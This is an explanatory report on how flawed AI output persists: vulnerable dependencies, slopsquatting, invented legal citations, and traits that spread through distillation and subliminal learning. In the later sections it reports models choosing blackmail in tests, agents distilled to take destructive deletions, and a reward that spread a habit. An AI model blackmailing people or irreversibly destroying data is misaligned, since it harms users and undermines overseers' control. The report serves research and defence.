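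The rates of vulnerable versions should be read with some caution. When a model named no version, the researchers counted the library's latest release, so some of the vulnerable versions counted did not come from the model's output. This has little effect on the result for GPT-5.4's comments, which named a version 95% of the time and included a vulnerable one in 46% of answers. The test also covered only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. A program may never use the vulnerable part of a library, and a version named in a comment is not installed unless a person or an agent acts on it.

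Switching models helps little because the models make many of the same choices. At least nine of the ten models chose each of these five vulnerable versions: Flask 2.3.3 and 3.1.2, Django REST framework 3.14.0, Django 6.0.1 and Requests 2.31.0. Django 6.0.1 is newer than almost all the models' training data, so its presence here probably comes mainly from the rule about missing versions. The preference for Requests 2.31.0 is clearer, as it made up 75% of the versions the models named for that library.

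Developers notice when a library version won't install. In a second test, on 724 tasks with ready-made test programs, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the tasks when they put library versions in comments, mostly because the libraries would not install. GPT-5.4 passed 49%, but its better compatibility also makes its vulnerable choices easier to miss. In the first test, 26% of its answers passed the compatibility check but included a vulnerable version, the highest share of any model.

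The researchers then tried changing the prompt:

| Prompt | Answers with a vulnerable version |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 37–56% |
| Instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities | 37–55% |
| List of safer versions supplied | 11–28% |
| List of safer versions and library documentation supplied | 12–27% |

A general warning barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. Giving the models a list of safer versions helped a lot, which suggests that they can follow such a list but can't reliably produce one. Some risk remained because every version of about 9% of the libraries had a known vulnerability, and the models added libraries that were not on the list.

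Finding a vulnerable version later can be easier than replacing it. Only 63 of the 1,289 vulnerable versions had a release in the same major series with no known vulnerabilities. Replacing the others would require a larger upgrade or a different library, and either could break the product.

Models also suggest outdated functions they learned from old code. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tried to correct this by editing the weights of three small models. The most effective existing method also changed unrelated answers. They reduced these side effects by limiting the edits to layers that mattered mainly for the outdated function. Even a perfect edit would not fix code that already contains the model's earlier suggestions.

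### Package names that anyone can register

Sometimes a model recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it, and developers who follow the suggestion then install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In the original study, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker can predict many of them.

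Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The open-weight model no longer did much worse than the others, but none beat the 3.59% rate of the best commercial model in the original study. All five models invented the same 104 names. The test did not include agents that can look up a package before recommending it, which may do much better.

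Attackers do not seem to be registering the names in large numbers. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had owners about six months later, and one of those packages had contained malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Some package names that models appear to invent are already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, and an automatic classifier flagged 179 of their package suggestions as invented. About half of the names existed on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, but their descriptions or other details looked suspicious. Some, such as `skimage`, resemble the name of a well-known library. These details alone do not prove that the packages are malicious.

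An invented package name can also become more dangerous with age. An installation command for a package that doesn't exist fails today, but if an attacker publishes malware under that name next year, anyone who follows the guide will install it, even if the model that wrote the guide has been retired by then.

### Invented citations

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer Charlotin, records court decisions about material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in mid-2025. Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026, and the legal-technology vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

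Some of this growth is probably because courts are checking more closely. The list mainly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses citations that nobody checked. It also doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain such errors.

Specialised legal tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools that look up sources before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Legal databases have also had to choose how to represent invented cases.

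A false reference in a scientific paper may face less scrutiny than one in a court filing, because no opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up. Later authors can copy it from the reference list without opening the source. A journal can publish a correction, but that won't change the copies readers have downloaded or the papers that repeated the reference.

### Finding and correcting old output

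A company that learns of a flaw first has to find out what the flawed version wrote. For code, the project's history may help, because many coding tools add a line to each commit naming the tool as a co-author. Liu and colleagues found traces of 29 tools this way. But some AI-written code carries no such label, and labels can mislead. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to AI agents and found that the agent alone had written the substantive changes in 67%. In another 22% a person had also made substantive changes, and in 6% a person had made all the substantive changes.

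If only one snapshot has the flaw, a useful record includes the model identifier, the time, the host and where the output went, not just the tool's name. The identifier should come from the response, because the name in the request may be an alias. When Churilov requested `deepseek-chat`, which was nominally DeepSeek V3.2, some responses had the identifier `deepseek-v4-flash` instead.

Code scanning works even without such records. Static analysis can search a whole project for database queries open to SQL injection, and `pip-audit` compares a program's Python libraries with a list of known vulnerabilities. These scans find only faults that someone has already described, and they need repeating because a library that passes today may turn out to have a vulnerability next month.

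Documents and decisions are harder to check. Suppose a company sends 2,000 invoices a day to a model that misreads 1 in 10,000. After a year, about 73 of its 730,000 records are wrong. Checking every record for a minute would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. If the company knows the flaw affects only tables with merged cells, and has recorded which 1% of invoices contain them, the check takes three weeks.

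The company could also run the old invoices through a corrected model and have people check only the answers that differ. This would be much cheaper, but would miss any error that both models make. Correcting the invoice record may not be enough if the company has already used the wrong total in a payment or a tax return. In a medical record, a wrong entry may have influenced a later diagnosis, so someone has to review that diagnosis too.

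### Who pays for the clean-up

Users bear most of the consequences of faulty output. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. When OpenAI fixed its image-encoding bug in September 2026, it likewise left customers to retry the affected work.

AI agents now do some of the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original change also wrote 70% of the confirmed fixes. But in Xia and Miller's more recent data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines. When the AI-written share of a project rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a human commit was a repair were about 9% higher the following month.

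AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that invented citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. They can also damage the reputation of judges named as authors of invented opinions. In another case, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training.

### Whether human errors are any different

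Human errors can last just as long. The Log4Shell flaw went unnoticed for eight years, and people were putting passwords in code and misreading invoices long before language models. The studies of code give no clear evidence that a particular AI-written fault lasts longer than a human one.

AI's speed makes a bigger difference. Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to one Anthropic project in a few weeks, far more than a person could have written or carefully reviewed in that time. Suppose a team merges 100 human-written changes a month and 2.3% need a fix. If it switches to agents, merges 200 changes a month and has to fix 3.7%, the number of fixes rises from about two a month to about seven. The extra code may be worth the extra fixes, but the team needs time to make them.

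AI errors are also more uniform than human ones. Programmers at unrelated companies make some of the same mistakes, but a shared model can give all of them the same insecure library version within a week. Attackers can then reuse one method on many products. The uniformity also helps with the clean-up, because one search rule can find the same mistake everywhere.

A model's errors can be harder to trace than a person's, because a colleague can often explain an old decision but a retired model can't be run again. They can also be easier to trace, because software can automatically save a model's identifier, prompt and answer, while few people record every source they consulted. A company that keeps such records may be able to find a model's mistakes faster than a former employee's.

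## Faulty output that returns through training data

A customer who moves to a newer model will still have an old flaw if the new model learned it from the old one's answers. A developer may train a new model on answers that its earlier models wrote. It may also use distillation, training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used answers from two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers). A developer may also collect web pages for training without knowing that a model wrote some of the text.

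### Why OpenAI's models talked about goblins

After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

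A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. A second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt instructed the model to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

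The prompt explained only part of this. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to training answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same tasks that did not. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as the creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they became more common without it by nearly the same proportion.

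OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step can carry a habit into a new model. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

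OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want Codex to mention goblins again.

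### From goblins to harmful habits

The goblins are useful evidence because the word is easy to count and OpenAI had the rewards, training data and user traffic needed to trace the habit. The same five steps could also spread a harmful habit. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, reusing those answers in training could spread overconfidence, which a word search would not detect.

The inference has weak points. OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from reused answers. Some may have come directly from the faulty reward, which OpenAI had not yet identified when GPT-5.5's training began. Developers also look harder for dangerous behaviour than for mentions of goblins, and a favourite word is a much simpler habit than a willingness to deceive.

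Google DeepMind has tested more serious traits in its Gemini models, which sometimes express doubt that the year is really 2026 and sometimes resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Its paper *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. The researchers therefore looked for the source of these traits in the fine-tuning examples.

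A version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned showed both traits after it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 of Olmo's prompts. The same starting model showed neither trait when it was trained instead on the answers Olmo's makers had used. The prompts were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the answers.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Some traits pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" built from the same base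 model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. At a few positions, teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens, called divergence tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that leaving these tokens out of the student's training mostly prevents the preference from transferring.

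The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, note that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but much less consistently in open ones. In the paper's own experiments, the effect generally disappeared when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. There was also no transfer with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and the paper concludes that the effect is a by-product of LoRA add-ons.

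Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must be related for a bias to transfer. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the two models must share a base model, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between every kind of pair they tested. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows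 how often a student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control did, and how large the effect was in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
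| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The models tested were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. A developer that builds several versions on one base model and reuses their answers as training data has more reason to worry about subliminal learning than one that trains on an unrelated company's output.

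### Habits hidden in correct answers

In practice, developers distil useful answers rather than random numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept a risk of human harm to reach a business goal. Both versions answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, which were unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

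Students trained on these answers picked up the teacher's attitude even though their base models differed from the teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 59% of test scenarios after learning from the careful teacher, but in only 31% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and barely appeared in Granite. The teacher's attitude also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could miss the change.

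Agents can also inherit unsafe behavior through training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out safe tasks. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion and used the rest to train a student agent with the same base model. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

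Part of that increase was a general effect of distillation, since a control student with a harmless teacher also became more destructive. The control's increase disappeared in a more realistic test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions had consequences. In that test, the deletion teacher's students still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of sessions, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

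### A scanning error in the training text

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Gizmodo's *A scanning error created a fake science term* reports that it may have originated when software scanning a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls read straight across two columns of text. According to the AI Incident Database, a translation error between Farsi and English put the phrase into papers published in 2017 and 2019.

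Researchers in Australia gave language models passages from the 1950s papers to see whether the models would continue with the phrase. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, GPT-3 did, but older models did not. The researchers think GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) calls that archive one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI.

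*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) calls the phrase a "digital fossil". Each new paper that repeats it adds another copy for later models to learn from, so correcting the 1959 scan would no longer be enough to remove it. The original error did not come from a language model, but a model's error could spread the same way once someone publishes it online.

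Some researchers fear a broader decline, called model collapse, if each generation of models trains mostly on the previous generation's output. Models would lose rare knowledge first. Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents written by a model mentions an obscure disease. If the next model trains on 10,000 such documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case that model won't learn about it or pass the knowledge on. The usual reply is that developers also train on human writing, which puts rare knowledge back in each generation. This limits collapse, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a specific flaw like the goblin habit, because the faulty examples would still be in the training data.

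### Filtering, replacing and keeping records

Filtering works best for flaws with fixed wording, and even then it can remove too much. A filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete articles that explain the mistake, as The Conversation points out.

For habits without fixed wording, replacing answers seems to work much better than deleting them. Google DeepMind identified small sets of prompts linked to Gemini's traits, such as those involving dates or role-play, which made up about 5 to 10% of the data. Deleting them had almost no effect, but using answers from the models that had taught Olmo removed the corresponding trait. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found much the same after training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4, which almost always chose blackmail in the test:

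| Training data | How often Nemotron chose blackmail |
|---|---|
| None of Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted (4.2% of the data) | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by a different model | 8.7% |

One possible explanation is that deletion leaves the student with no good example to follow in role-play, so it falls back on milder signs of the same tendency in the remaining answers. However, the replacement answers have to be new. When Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers, the teachers' influence remained, and the rewriting sometimes caused further changes in behaviour.

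Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the text, but leaving them out of training narrowed the gap between the two teachers' students by 28% for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens. To find these tokens, a developer needs a second teacher without the flaw, so it must already know what the flaw is. Supervised fine-tuning for safety after distillation made the students less careful. Preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, made them more careful, but the harm-accepting teacher's student remained less careful than one taught by the unmodified model.

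Removing a faulty reward stops it from producing more bad examples, but the developer still has to deal separately with the bad examples already saved and any models already trained on them.

If each training example included the identifier of the model that wrote it, a developer that found a flaw in one snapshot could replace all of that snapshot's answers and see which later models had learned from them. A developer would need these records to trace overconfidence, which it can't find by searching for a word, as OpenAI could with goblins. Developers can keep such records for answers they generate themselves, but web text is rarely labeled with the model that wrote it. Outsiders can't do this tracing because OpenAI and many other developers don't publish precise details of their training data.

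Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have little effect with one training method and a strong effect with another, so even complete records wouldn't show how much of a flaw had passed on. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher, the model that wrote the examples, determines which tasks its misbehaviour spreads to most strongly, while the training data control how much of it spreads. A developer that knows which model wrote its examples can still test the new model first on the tasks where the old one misbehaved.
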